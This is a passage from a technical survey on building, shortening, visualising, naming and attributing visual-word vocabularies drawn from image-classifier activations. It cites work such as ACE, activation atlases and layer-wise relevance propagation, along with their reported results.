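| 256 words | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 512 words | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 512 words merged to 176 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

On average, the merged vocabulary did as well as 256 unmerged words, with about a third fewer words to inspect. But the scores varied widely by part. Going from 64 to 256 words barely raised the score for wheels but nearly doubled it for headlights. Merging 512 words into 176 left the rear-light score unchanged but lowered the headlight score from 0.53 to 0.41. The test slightly favors larger vocabularies, because the score comes from the best word for each keypoint and a larger vocabulary has more candidates.

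The other merged vocabularies ranged from 201 words for buses to 257 for motorbikes. Wang and colleagues expected classes with more varied appearance to need more words, but they knew of no way to measure this variety in advance.

### Merging words with the same class information

*Object Categorization by Learned Universal Visual Dictionary* (Winn, Criminisi and Minka, 2005) merges words when keeping them separate does not help to distinguish classes, whether or not they look alike. Its descriptors came from hand-designed filters, but the method needs only word counts and class labels, so it would also work with activation words.

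They began with 240 photographs in which people had roughly outlined objects of nine classes, such as cows, cars and sky. After clustering the filter responses into as many as 5,000 words, they counted the words in each outlined region. The algorithm then considers every possible pair of words and makes the merge that most increases

$$\tilde P = \frac{P(H \mid \hat c)}{P(H \mid \hat c) + P(H \mid c_{\text{same}})}$$

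Here *H* is the word proportions of all the training regions after the merge, *ĉ* is their true labels, and *c*<sub>same</sub> is a labelling that puts every region in one class. A simple statistical model of each class gives the probabilities. Maximising *P*(*H* | *ĉ*) alone would merge everything into a single word, since all regions would then have the same word proportions. The second term in the denominator penalises merges that make the classes harder to tell apart. The algorithm stops when no merge increases the score, so it also determines the vocabulary size.

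Winn and colleagues illustrate this with three words and two classes. Regions of the first class contain words *a* and *b*, while regions of the second contain mostly *c*. Merging *a* with *b* makes regions of the first class more alike without bringing the classes closer together, whereas merging either of them with *c* would make the classes harder to tell apart.

In the main test, the algorithm reduced 2,000 words to 216. A classifier using the smaller vocabulary was right 93.4% of the time, the same as a slower classifier using all 2,000 words. On a harder collection, the vocabulary shrank from 1,200 words to 134, and accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 76.9% for the slower kind of classifier using all 1,200. The final size levelled off at about 230 words as the initial vocabulary grew.

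Fulkerson, Vedaldi and Soatto, in *Localizing Objects with Smart Dictionaries* (2008), used a faster method based on the information bottleneck, the principle of compressing data while keeping what it reveals about a chosen variable. They measured how much a word reveals about the class by the mutual information

$$I(x,c)=\sum_{x}\sum_{c}P(x,c)\log\frac{P(x,c)}{P(x)P(c)}$$

where *P*(*x*, *c*) is the share of all word occurrences that are word *x* in class *c*. At each step, the algorithm merges the two words whose merger loses the least information. Merging can never increase this quantity, so the user has to decide when to stop.

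Fulkerson and colleagues compressed a vocabulary of 8,000 words eightfold without losing accuracy on bicycles, cars or people. They also compared compressed vocabularies with k-means vocabularies of the same size for finding an object's pixels. For people, precision and recall were equal at 47.1% with five compressed words and at 32.1% with five k-means words. With 200 words, the gap narrowed to 49.7% against 46.5%. Compression matters most when the final vocabulary has to be very small, as it does when a person has to read it.

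These methods preserve information about the class but not necessarily visual coherence. If the ratio of two words' frequencies is the same in every class, merging them loses no mutual information, even if one shows wheels and the other number plates. The merged word could be strong evidence for a car but have no sensible name. Winn and colleagues note that their method merges uninformative words instead of dropping them, which can create a word that mixes different kinds of background. Someone who wants readable words could allow merges only between centres that are also close in activation space. To explain a classifier, it would make sense to use the classes it predicts instead of the true labels, so that the merges preserve distinctions the classifier makes.

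### Mining combinations of channels

Frequent-itemset mining finds recurring patterns without clustering. Database researchers developed it to discover which products shoppers buy together. Each purchase is a "transaction" containing several items, and an algorithm searches for sets of items that appear together in many transactions.

In *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (2015), Li, Liu and colleagues treated image patches as transactions and the channels of a network layer as items. They passed each patch through the network, took the 4,096 outputs of the first fully connected layer, and recorded only which 20 were largest. This discards the strengths of the activations, so they measured how much accuracy was lost when classifying photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene. Accuracy was 65.2% with all the values, 56.3% with only the 20 largest, and 59.2% when those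 20 were set to 1. A list of the most strongly responding channels therefore retains much of the useful information, but not all of it.

Two measures determine which sets of channels to keep. The support of a set *P* is the fraction of transactions that contain it. The confidence of a rule "*P* implies *a*" is the fraction of those transactions that also contain *a*:

$$\mathrm{conf}(P\to a)=\frac{\mathrm{supp}(P\cup\{a\})}{\mathrm{supp}(P)}$$

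For example, suppose the strongest channels in five patches are {3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. The set {1, 4} occurs in four of the five, so its support is 0.8. Two of those four also contain channel 3, so the rule "{1, 4} implies 3" has a confidence of 0.5.

Li and colleagues added each patch's class label to its transaction and looked for rules that end in the label. High support means the pattern recurs, and high confidence means it occurs mainly in the target class. Checking every possible set of channels would take far too long, but a set can't be more common than the smaller sets inside it, so the algorithm starts with single channels and extends only the sets that are common enough.

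The search still returns a great many overlapping patterns. Li and colleagues ranked them by coverage, the number of different images that contain them, which prevents a texture repeated across one image from ranking highly. They then merged related patterns in the following way:

1. Take the pattern with the highest coverage and train a simple detector on its patches.
2. Find the other patterns whose patches score above a threshold on that detector, on average.
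3. Add those patterns to the group, retrain the detector and search again until nothing more qualifies.
4. Set the group aside and start again with the patterns that remain.

Merging patterns before selecting them consistently gave better classification than selecting by coverage alone. The gains levelled off at around 50 merged patterns per class, which is few enough for a person to inspect.

*Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) changed which patches enter the analysis. It took patches from the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the regions supporting a network's prediction. It took the activations from a pass over the whole image, because a patch that is enlarged and fed to the network separately is unlike the training images. Each transaction listed the most active channels of the last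 convolutional layer and the predicted class.

Some of the resulting channel sets were specific to one class, and others appeared in several. One pair of channels in ResNet-50 occurred in patches of Siberian huskies, malamutes and other similar dogs. Another pair occurred mostly in patches of fish, but also in two patches from the "ambulance" class.

To check that the channels mattered, Meynen and colleagues zeroed the ones they had found for each class. In VGG-16, this lowered average accuracy from 71.6% to 45.7%, while zeroing ten random channels lowered it only to 71.4%. The drop in ResNet-50 was smaller, from 76.1% to 68.6%. The mined channels clearly affect the predictions, but a smaller set can have nearly the same effect. Zeroing about half as many channels, chosen by an earlier method, lowered accuracy to 50.5% in VGG-16 and 69.7% in ResNet-50.

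### ACE: clustering whole segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) combines clustering with tests of recurrence and importance in a procedure called ACE. For a single class, ACE produces a short list of visual words, called "concepts" in the paper. It was tested on the network Inception-V3 with 100 ImageNet classes.

ACE starts with 50 images of the class and divides each into segments, regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. It then pads each segment with grey, resizes it to the network's normal input size and records the activations in a late layer. Each descriptor therefore represents an irregular region that the network processed separately, not one position in a complete image.

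K-means groups the segments into 25 clusters, and ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre. A cluster survives if it passes any one of these tests:

- Its segments come from more than half of the images.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more segments than there are images.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are images.

With 50 images, the last two tests require more than 50 and more than 100 segments, respectively, so they must use the cluster's size before ACE trims it to 40.

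Finally, ACE gives each surviving concept an importance score called TCAV. This is the fraction of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the direction associated with the concept.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts on 30 people. In the first test, participants saw six segments and picked out the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, they saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept's segments as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common answers.

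These results show that people can see what the segments in a cluster have in common. ACE makes this easier by discarding the segments furthest from the cluster's centre, so the first test gives little evidence about borderline cases. The naming results are weaker. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head", and these names could lead to different ideas of what the network detects.

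Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the network. They segmented 1,000 new images and assigned each segment to its closest concept. When given only the segments for the five most important concepts, the network recovered roughly 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those segments made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly.

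Some concepts revealed unexpected associations. Players' jerseys, not the ball, were the most important concept for "basketball", and 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. Some near-duplicates also remained, such as one class's separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, which all had similarly high scores. It is unclear whether the network treats them differently or k-means split a single pattern.

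The length of the final list is partly a matter of convenience. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses the same number of images and the same three levels of segmentation but produces 10 clusters per class by default. Users can change all of these settings.

### The problem with discarding rare words

Requiring words to recur shortens the vocabulary, but it can remove the words an auditor is looking for. Suppose 2% of a network's training images of horses carry a photographer's watermark, and the network has learned to treat the watermark as strong evidence for "horse". A random sample of 50 horse images has a 36% chance of containing no watermark. If one appears, its cluster will almost certainly fail ACE's tests. An auditor would need about 150 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one watermark.

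Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one image of a police van. ACE removes it as unrelated to the class, which is reasonable if the aim is to summarise what police vans usually look like to the network. However, the grass could still have a large effect on the network's score for that image, and we can't tell from its rarity whether it does. Conversely, they found that asphalt appears in almost every image of a police van but is unimportant for the prediction.

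Rare patterns are at a disadvantage even before anyone filters the vocabulary. In *Semantic-enriched Visual Vocabulary Construction in a Weakly Supervised Context*, Rizoiu, Velcin and Lallich (2015) note the argument that k-means centres concentrate in dense regions, leaving sparser but equally informative regions under-represented. A watermark may therefore never get its own word. If it does, a merging rule based on squared distance can still absorb that word into another, because merging a small cluster adds little squared distance. The mining by Meynen and colleagues has a similar bias, since they required a set of channels to occur in at least half of the transactions.

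The recurrence rules are still defensible, because most one-image clusters are probably accidents and inspecting thousands of them would defeat the purpose of a short vocabulary. Importance scores also need examples, and according to Ghorbani and colleagues, TCAV works well with 10 to 20 per concept. A word from a single image may not have that many, and even if it does, they all share the same lighting and background, so the score may reflect the scene instead of the pattern.

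An auditor can reduce the risk by measuring each word's importance before applying a frequency rule. The simplest check for a rare word is to cover its patches in the few images that contain it and measure how much the class score changes. This does not require many examples. Words with a large effect can then be kept on a separate list, however rare they are.

Another option is to change which images the vocabulary is built from. Rizoiu and colleagues built a separate vocabulary for each image label and then combined them, so that patterns associated with an uncommon label were not outnumbered by those from the rest of the collection. An auditor could similarly build a vocabulary from the images that a network misclassifies. If the watermark makes the network mistake other animals for horses, it may be rare among all images but common among those errors, so the same recurrence rule would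 keep it.

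## Turning a word into something a person can see and name

Each word in a shortened vocabulary is still a cluster centre. In the fourth pooling layer of VGG-16, that centre is a list of 512 numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the word stands for wheels or sky. To interpret the word, a researcher needs pictures that represent the cluster fairly, and usually a name that other people would also choose.

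### Patches and averages

The simplest way to display a visual word is to show patches of the images that its activation vectors came from. The researcher records the image and position behind each vector, sorts the word's vectors by their distance from its centre, and crops the receptive fields of the nearest ones. Neighbouring positions produce almost the same crop, so it helps to take at most one patch per image.

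The patches nearest a cluster's centre can make a visual word look more consistent than it is. A loose cluster may have six nearly identical wheels at its centre and a mixture of headlights, badges and wheel arches further out. Someone who sees only the six wheels will call the word "wheel". Random patches from the cluster reveal the mixture, so Wang and colleagues displayed both the six nearest patches and six random ones. For words, the random patches often looked as alike as the nearest ones, but this was less true for single channels.

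However, the random patches came from the 500 best matches, not the whole cluster. If a word has 5,000 members, those 500 are the closest tenth, and viewers can't judge the rest from the display. A stricter test would sample from all the members and include some near the boundary with a neighboring word.

An average can summarise many more patches in one picture. Wang and colleagues averaged the colours of the best 500 patches and also their edge maps, which mark only outlines. The edge maps help when colour varies, since red and white cars average to pink but the rims of their wheels still line up. A sharp average means most patches have the same shape in the same place. A blurred one is harder to interpret, because the patches may show different things or the same thing shifted by a few pixels.

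### Which pixels belong to the word?

These displays crop each patch to its theoretical receptive field. In the fifth pooling layer of VGG-16, that field covers almost the whole image, so two patches that share a wheel may look different because their surroundings differ. Wang and colleagues noticed that the patches for each word looked less alike in this layer than in earlier ones, and suspected that the effective receptive field was much smaller than the crop. To estimate it, they traced each response back through the network to the input pixels and kept those whose contribution was above a threshold. Within this smaller region, the patches looked more alike.

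A crop that is too wide can also lead to the wrong name. If every patch shows most of a car but only the wheel hub affects the activation vector, people will probably say "car". A crop that is too tight hides context that the network used. One solution is to show the surroundings and mark the relevant part. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vision transformer that locates runways. For each learned direction, it shows the patches that respond most strongly, with some of the surrounding image and a red outline around the patch itself. The paper studies directions instead of clusters, but the same display would suit visual words equally well.

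In a transformer, though, the outline marks only the vector's place in the grid, and attention may have mixed information from outside the outline into the vector. In the examples that Valentin and colleagues published, the outlined patches do contain recognisable runway markings, tarmac edges and horizons, but the researchers describe the selection as slightly curated.

A recent dispute concerns a related assumption about what patch vectors contain. The last step of a classifier normally converts one vector for the whole image into class scores. In patch decoding, researchers apply that step to each patch's vector, which produces a map of, say, "elephant" scores. They commonly expect the patches covering the elephant to score highest. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli tested this in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) on a large collection of images with marked objects. For each image, they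 compared the average score of the object's patches with that of the background patches. The table sorts the models by how often the object scored higher.

| Type of model | Models tested | Object higher in at least two-thirds of images | In one-third to two-thirds | In under one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 25 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Image–text models | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

As expected, the object usually scored higher than the background in most classifiers, and in many it did so in more than 95% of images. But in DeiT-S/16, one of the exceptions, the object scored higher in only 1.4% of images. Poor accuracy alone does not explain the exceptions, since almost all the models classified more than 88% of the images correctly. The background usually scored higher in all the image–text models, such as CLIP, which learn to match photographs with captions.

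Other researchers had already noticed the reversed maps in CLIP and treated them as a defect to repair. Schaffer and colleagues argue that there was never good reason to expect the maps to match the object. They prove that a very simple transformer can produce the same optimal class scores whether its object patches score higher than, lower than, or almost the same as the background. Training therefore need not favour any of these patterns. In experiments with small transformers and artificial images, changing only the random starting point sometimes changed the pattern.

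This result does not show that visual words fail in transformers, because wheel patches could form a tidy cluster even in a model whose background patches score higher for "car". Schaffer and colleagues also did not measure how much of a patch's vector comes from the rest of the image. A researcher could test this by keeping the pixels of one patch, replacing everything around it, and checking whether its vector still receives the same word. Without such a test, naming a transformer's words from the outlined patches alone is risky.

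### Rebuilding images from words

Converting all the words of an image back into pixels shows how much of the image they preserve. Kato and Harada (2015), in *Image Reconstruction from Bag-of-Visual-Words*, did this using only the word counts. Their words came from SIFT descriptors, not network activations. They took a 13×13 grid of overlapping patches from each 128-pixel-wide image and assigned each patch one of 8,192 words. The bag therefore contained 169 words without their positions, so the method had to work out where each one belonged.

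Let *x<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if word *i* of the 169 goes in place *k*, and 0 otherwise. Kato and Harada looked for the arrangement with the lowest cost

$$E(x)=\lambda\sum_{i,j,k,l} C^{a}_{ijkl}\,x_{ik}\,x_{jl}+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i,k} C^{p}_{ik}\,x_{ik}$$

The first sum penalises pairs of nearby words that rarely occur in that relative position. The second penalises words in unusual places, such as a patch of sky at the bottom. Both penalties are negative logarithms of frequencies in a million other photographs. The best results came from a *λ* of 0.8, which gives most weight to the pairs.

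There are far too many arrangements of the visual words to check them all, so the method used an approximate search that took about 50 seconds per image. The search put 26% of the words in exactly the right place, compared with 1.4% for a random arrangement. The method then converted each word into a typical patch and blended the overlapping patches.

Kato and Harada rebuilt 101 images of different objects and asked 100 people which of three pictures most resembled the original. People chose the reconstruction 87% of the time, the picture from an existing method for drawing image features 6.5% of the time, and the photograph with the most similar word counts, out of a million, 6.1% of the time. The reconstructions clearly beat the alternatives, but the test didn't measure how often people could have identified the object without seeing the original. The method worked best on simple objects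 against plain backgrounds.

Vocabulary size mainly affected the arrangement of the patches. With 2,048 or more words, the reconstructions looked good. With 512 or fewer, shapes began to break up, and one chair disappeared. But when Kato and Harada supplied the correct positions, objects remained identifiable with only 128 words. Evidently, a word from a small vocabulary can preserve roughly what a patch looks like without enough detail to show where it belongs.

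Some of the layout in these pictures comes from the million other photographs. The method finds a typical arrangement of the words, so it would probably reconstruct an upside-down car the right way up. This is less of a problem when the aim is to picture what a classifier responds to. Kato and Harada trained simple classifiers on the word counts and, for each classifier, drew the combination of words that it scored highest. The picture for "Joshua tree" contained a clear horizon, which suggests that the classifier used the desert landscape as well as the tree. For each class, Kato and Harada chose the clearest of five attempts by hand.

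In *Seeing through bag-of-visual-word glasses*, Freytag, Rühle and colleagues (2014) kept the words in their original positions and tested whether people could recognise the scene. Using another hand-designed descriptor, which records edge directions, they redrew photographs of 15 kinds of scene with vocabularies of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 words, and also from the descriptors before clustering. Twenty people, most of them the researchers' colleagues, named the type of scene in these pictures and in the original photographs.

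People did better as the vocabulary grew, but a computer classifier that used word counts beat them at every vocabulary size, with the largest gap at 32 words. People still did worse than the classifier when they saw pictures drawn from the unclustered descriptors, and beat it only when they saw the original photographs. Freytag and colleagues concluded that the descriptors, more than the clustering, had removed what people needed. The classifier had also learned from 100 examples of each scene described by word counts, so it could use patterns that are hard for a person to see. A word that looks meaningless when drawn may therefore still be useful to a classifier.

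Both studies used hand-designed descriptors, so their results may not carry over to activation words. Researchers can visualise activation words by training a generative network to produce the images or by optimising an image directly.

### Semantic dictionaries and activation atlases

Feature visualisation can optimise a picture for each neuron in a layer. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used these pictures to explain the activation vector at one position in an image. They paired every neuron with its picture, sorted the pairs by how active the neuron was at that position, and called the result a semantic dictionary. For a position on a Labrador's head, the list might start with pictures that resemble a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

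*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* favors pictures over names because names lose detail. The network it studies, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has several neurons for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the ear's droopiness, length and surroundings. Calling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Other patterns are familiar but have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The paper notes that the same method works for combinations of neurons, so it could also supply pictures for visual words.

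A year later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drew common combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They compare neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet. Letters are enough to write anything in English, but seeing how they combine into words tells a reader much more about what English can express. (If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already easy to interpret, this comparison undersells them.) An activation atlas is a map of such combinations for one layer, built as follows:

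1. Put a million training images through the network and keep the activation vector from one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use a dimensionality-reduction algorithm, such as UMAP or t-SNE, to place the vectors on a flat map with similar ones close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average all the vectors in each cell.
4. Use feature visualisation to draw a picture for each average.
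5. Label each cell with the class it most supports, and optionally make the picture larger where the cell contains more vectors.

To draw an average vector *v*, Carter and colleagues optimised an image so that its activation vector *h* gave a high value of

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}$$

This is the dot product of the two vectors multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product alone can be high because a few channels respond very strongly. The cosine is higher when an image activates all the channels in the right proportions, and scaling vectors to length one has a similar effect in clustering.

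In the atlas of a middle layer of InceptionV1, animal heads occupy one region and lead into fur, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then beaches and water. Carter and colleagues used the atlases to predict the network's mistakes. One picture that separated "great white shark" from "grey whale" seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its answer to "great white shark". They then tried ten patches for each of several such ideas, on 1,000 images of the original class, and produced the intended mistake in about two out of five images. They had picked promising comparisons, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole atlas, but it shows that some of the pictures were accurate enough to predict the network's behaviour.

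An atlas cell resembles a visual word, since both represent many similar activation vectors by their average. The researcher sets the grid lines that separate the cells, and a user can zoom in by switching to smaller cells. K-means instead chooses centres that lie close to many actual vectors. Carter and colleagues found that k-means and two other clustering methods produced less interpretable pictures than the atlas, although k-means might be expected to do better because of how it chooses centres. They call this judgement subjective and give no measurements, but it's a reason to show a visual word's patches as well as an optimised image.

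An atlas can change noticeably with the settings for the flat map or the grid, and averaging can hide an important pattern that shares a cell with others. An atlas also contains only combinations that occur in the sampled images, although 100,000 vectors were often enough.

### Do people agree on groups and names?

A visual word is a group of patches whose vectors are close together. People might group the patches differently, and might not agree with one another. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to do the grouping by hand, using 691 photographs of 12 bird species.

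Researchers first attached a small network to a bird classifier that reproduced the classifier's scores from only five features per species, compared with 4,096 in the original layer. For each photograph, they kept the features that together supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species, usually one to three, and highlighted the image region responsible for each, producing about 1,500 regions. Participants then sorted each species' regions into groups, named the groups, and left out any region they could not place.

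For most species, participants left between 20% and 40% of the regions unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones to leave out. Most often all five named a region, and the next most common result was that none did. Some unnamed regions lay along the edge of the image or on vague background. Others made sense to the participant but had too few similar regions to form a group, so a larger collection of images might have helped.

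Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two people's groups by pairing each group from one person with at most one from the other. On average, 78% of the regions that both people had named fell into matching groups. The figure rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's, as when one person separates "open wing" from "body" and another calls both "wing". Both figures are high, but they include agreement by chance, which could be considerable when a species has only a few groups.

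The names were less consistent. Two people often chose names where one included the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", but the rate of exact matches varied widely between pairs of people. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues concluded that the words should not be trusted to mean exactly the same thing to everyone. In the naming test of ACE, people also often chose different names for the same concept. It's safer to show a word's patches next to its name than to report the name alone.

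The groups also did not match the network's features neatly. The share of a feature's named regions that belonged to its main group ranged from 37% for the species with the poorest match to 77% for the species with the best. A feature can therefore matter to the score without corresponding to one thing that people would name.

Even imperfect names can help someone audit a classifier. In one participant's groups, the eye alone explained 88% of the photographs of black-capped vireos. An ornithologist could then ask whether the eye is enough to tell this bird from similar species.

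The method in *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) starts with names instead of clusters of image patches. Annotators look at the regions that most affect a prediction and describe each object and its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". Software corrects the spelling and merges similar terms, and statistical tests then find the terms most strongly associated with each predicted class. Annotators can therefore name separately the properties that a cluster combines. The paper gives the example of an ACE cluster with patches of grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark's belly, where the common element could be the colour or the shark.

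The researchers tested the method on classifiers with known flaws. In one test, they stamped photographs of pedestrians of one gender with a date and those of the other with a date and time, so that a classifier could tell the genders apart by the stamp. The method correctly ranked "hour" and "minute" highest. But the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, for 300 images per task, and agreed beforehand on how detailed to be. The experiments therefore show that consistent names can expose a flaw, but they don't show that people without such an agreement would name things as consistently.

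### Searching without a vocabulary

Someone who already has a region in mind does not need a vocabulary. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) describes a tool that lets a user highlight any part of an image and find similar parts of other images. The tool joins the activation vectors under the highlighted area into one long vector. It then slides an area of the same shape across the activations of every image in a collection and ranks the matches by cosine similarity. Unlike a bag of words, this comparison preserves the arrangement within the region.

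One example used a classifier of chest X-rays and an image from a patient with an enlarged heart. Highlighting the heart returned the hearts of other patients with the condition, and images of such patients generally had higher similarity scores than the rest. Highlighting a lung returned patients with mixed diagnoses, and the scores were nearly the same for patients with and without the condition. This suggests that the information linked to the diagnosis lies in the heart region, where a doctor would look for it.

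In another example, the network identified animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Animals matched others of their kind from different cameras with similarities of around 0.9. When Ulrich and Fong highlighted a patch of background, only images from the same location scored above 0.7. The network's description of an animal therefore seemed to depend little on the camera's location. Ulrich and Fong stress that such searches are qualitative and need measurements to back them up.

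A search finds only patterns the user thinks to look for, whereas a vocabulary can reveal patterns nobody was looking for. But searching has an advantage for rare patterns. An auditor who notices a photographer's watermark in one image can immediately search for it in other images, even if k-means never gave the watermark its own word.

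## Tying words to the classifier's decision

A visual word, such as the asphalt that ACE found in images of police vans, can describe a network's activations well and still have little or no effect on its output. To explain a decision, a researcher has to determine how much evidence each word provides for the class.

### One contribution per word

This is easiest when word counts are the classifier's only input. A linear classifier calculates the class evidence as

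$$s = b + \sum_{k} w_k\, y_k$$

where *y<sub>k</sub>* is the number of times word *k* occurs in the image, *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and *b* is a constant. The product *w<sub>k</sub>y<sub>k</sub>* is the word's contribution. In the earlier example of a 2×2 grid, word 1 occurred once and word 2 three times. If their weights are 2 and −0.4 and the constant is 0.4, word 1 contributes 2, word 2 contributes −1.2, and the score is 1.2.

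These contributions are exact but easy to over-interpret. Every position has one label, so the counts in this example always add up to 4. Adding 1 to both weights and subtracting 4 from the constant would leave every score unchanged, but word 2's contribution would go from −1.2 to 1.8. Only the difference between the weights is fixed, so changing one position from word 2 to word 1 raises the score by 2.4 with either set of weights.

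If two near-duplicate visual words, such as two that both represent wheels, always occur together in the same proportion, training can give all the weight to one of them, and the other will look irrelevant. Merging the two words before training avoids this.

### From words back to pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation carries the score back from the words to the image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for both bag-of-words classifiers and neural networks. Each step divides the score into smaller shares without changing the total. For a linear classifier with *K* words, the steps are:

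1. Give each word its contribution plus an equal part of the constant, *w<sub>k</sub>y<sub>k</sub>* + *b*/*K*.
2. Divide each word's share among its descriptors, in proportion to how much each one added to the count. With hard assignment, they all get the same amount. If a word does not occur in the image, divide its share equally among all the descriptors.
3. Spread each descriptor's share evenly over the pixels of its region, then add up the shares at each pixel.

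In the example, word 1 gets 2.2 and word 2 gets −1. The bottom-left descriptor is the only one assigned to word 1, so it gets all of the 2.2. The other three split the −1 equally and get about −0.33 each. The total is still 1.2.

Bach and colleagues point out that the shares can add up to the score without being meaningful. Suppose we divided the score of 1.2 in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. Word 1 would get 0.75 and word 2 would get 0.45. These add up to 1.2, but word 2 now seems to support the class despite its negative weight.

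One test of the method used artificial images and a classifier trained to detect whether a small tile contained a polygon. Some tiles also contained circles. Pixels near polygons received positive relevance and pixels near circles received slightly negative relevance, although neither the labels nor the word counts included the shapes' locations. Because the classifier was not linear, the first step was an approximation.

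Heatmaps of these shares can show that a classifier gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an extension of the bag of visual words. A Fisher vector uses soft assignment and records how the descriptors differ from each word's centre. Both classifiers learned to recognise 20 types of object in photographs. The table gives average precision for three of these types and the part of the image that received most of the relevance in the published examples.

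| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network | Most relevant to Fisher vectors | Most relevant to deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 0.50 | 0.74 | Wool texture | Outline of the sheep |
| Boat | 0.71 | 0.77 | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Horse | 0.80 | 0.82 | Copyright tag in the corner | The horse |

The horse classifier is a real case of the watermark problem. The bottom-left corner also stood out when Bach and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of many horse images, so many of the photographs evidently carried a copyright tag there. Removing the tag from one image completely changed the Fisher-vector heatmap but barely affected the network's. The two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on horses, so testing them on similar photographs would not have revealed the difference.

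To check the heatmaps, they replaced descriptors with randomly generated ones, starting with the most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster this way than when they replaced descriptors in random order. They also divided the average relevance of pixels outside an object's labelled box by the average inside it. This ratio was generally higher for Fisher vectors than for the network, especially for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky are useful clues.

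Spreading relevance evenly over each descriptor's region makes the heatmaps blurry. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) made them 16 times finer by using the known positions of SIFT's 4×4 cells. For a photograph of a dog in the snow, the sharper map showed that the Fisher-vector classifier responded to dark pebbles that resembled eyes, while the network responded to an arrangement of eyes above a nose.

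Activation words need a different solution, because a single receptive field can cover most of the image. Relevance propagation can continue through the network's earlier layers, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the unit's weighted sum. The heatmap is then as detailed as the image. Bach and colleagues note, however, that a fine map shows local cues such as edges, while a coarse map shows the general area that supplied the evidence.

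### Putting a word layer inside the network

The Fisher-vector classifier has a built-in visual vocabulary, but an ordinary deep network doesn't. *This Looks Like That* (2018) warns that example patterns found after training may not explain a network's decisions faithfully, because the network doesn't use them in its computation. One response is to put a layer of visual words just before the final classification, so that every score depends on those words.

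Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, did this with soft assignment, since training needs outputs that change smoothly. For the activation vector *f<sub>u</sub>* at position *u*, the weight of word *k* is

$$a_k(f_u)=\frac{e^{-\alpha\lVert f_u-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\alpha\lVert f_u-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is the word's centre and *α* controls how strongly the nearest word dominates. The layer averages the weights over all positions, and the final classification layer uses these averages in place of the original activations. Nakka and Salzmann set *α* to 100. With two words at squared distances of 0.40 and 0.41, the nearer word gets 73% of the weight. At 0.40 and 0.45, it gets over 99%, which is almost hard assignment.

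To picture the words, they used a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn lists of random numbers into realistic images. For each cluster centre, they searched for an input that produced an image with features close to the centre. They then replaced the centre with the features of the generated image, so that the picture matched the word exactly.

The word layer had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object, the network with the word layer was 87.95% accurate, compared with 87.54% for the original network. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 92.43% to 91.81% with the word layer. On two simpler collections, it fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

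Each of these words, however, represents a typical whole image rather than part of an object, such as a car of a certain colour seen from a certain angle. This is because Nakka and Salzmann averaged the activation vectors over each image before clustering the averages separately for each class. The explanation for a "car" prediction is therefore an image of another car. It can show which variety of car had the most similar activations, but not whether the wheels mattered. Nakka and Salzmann planned to extend the method to parts.

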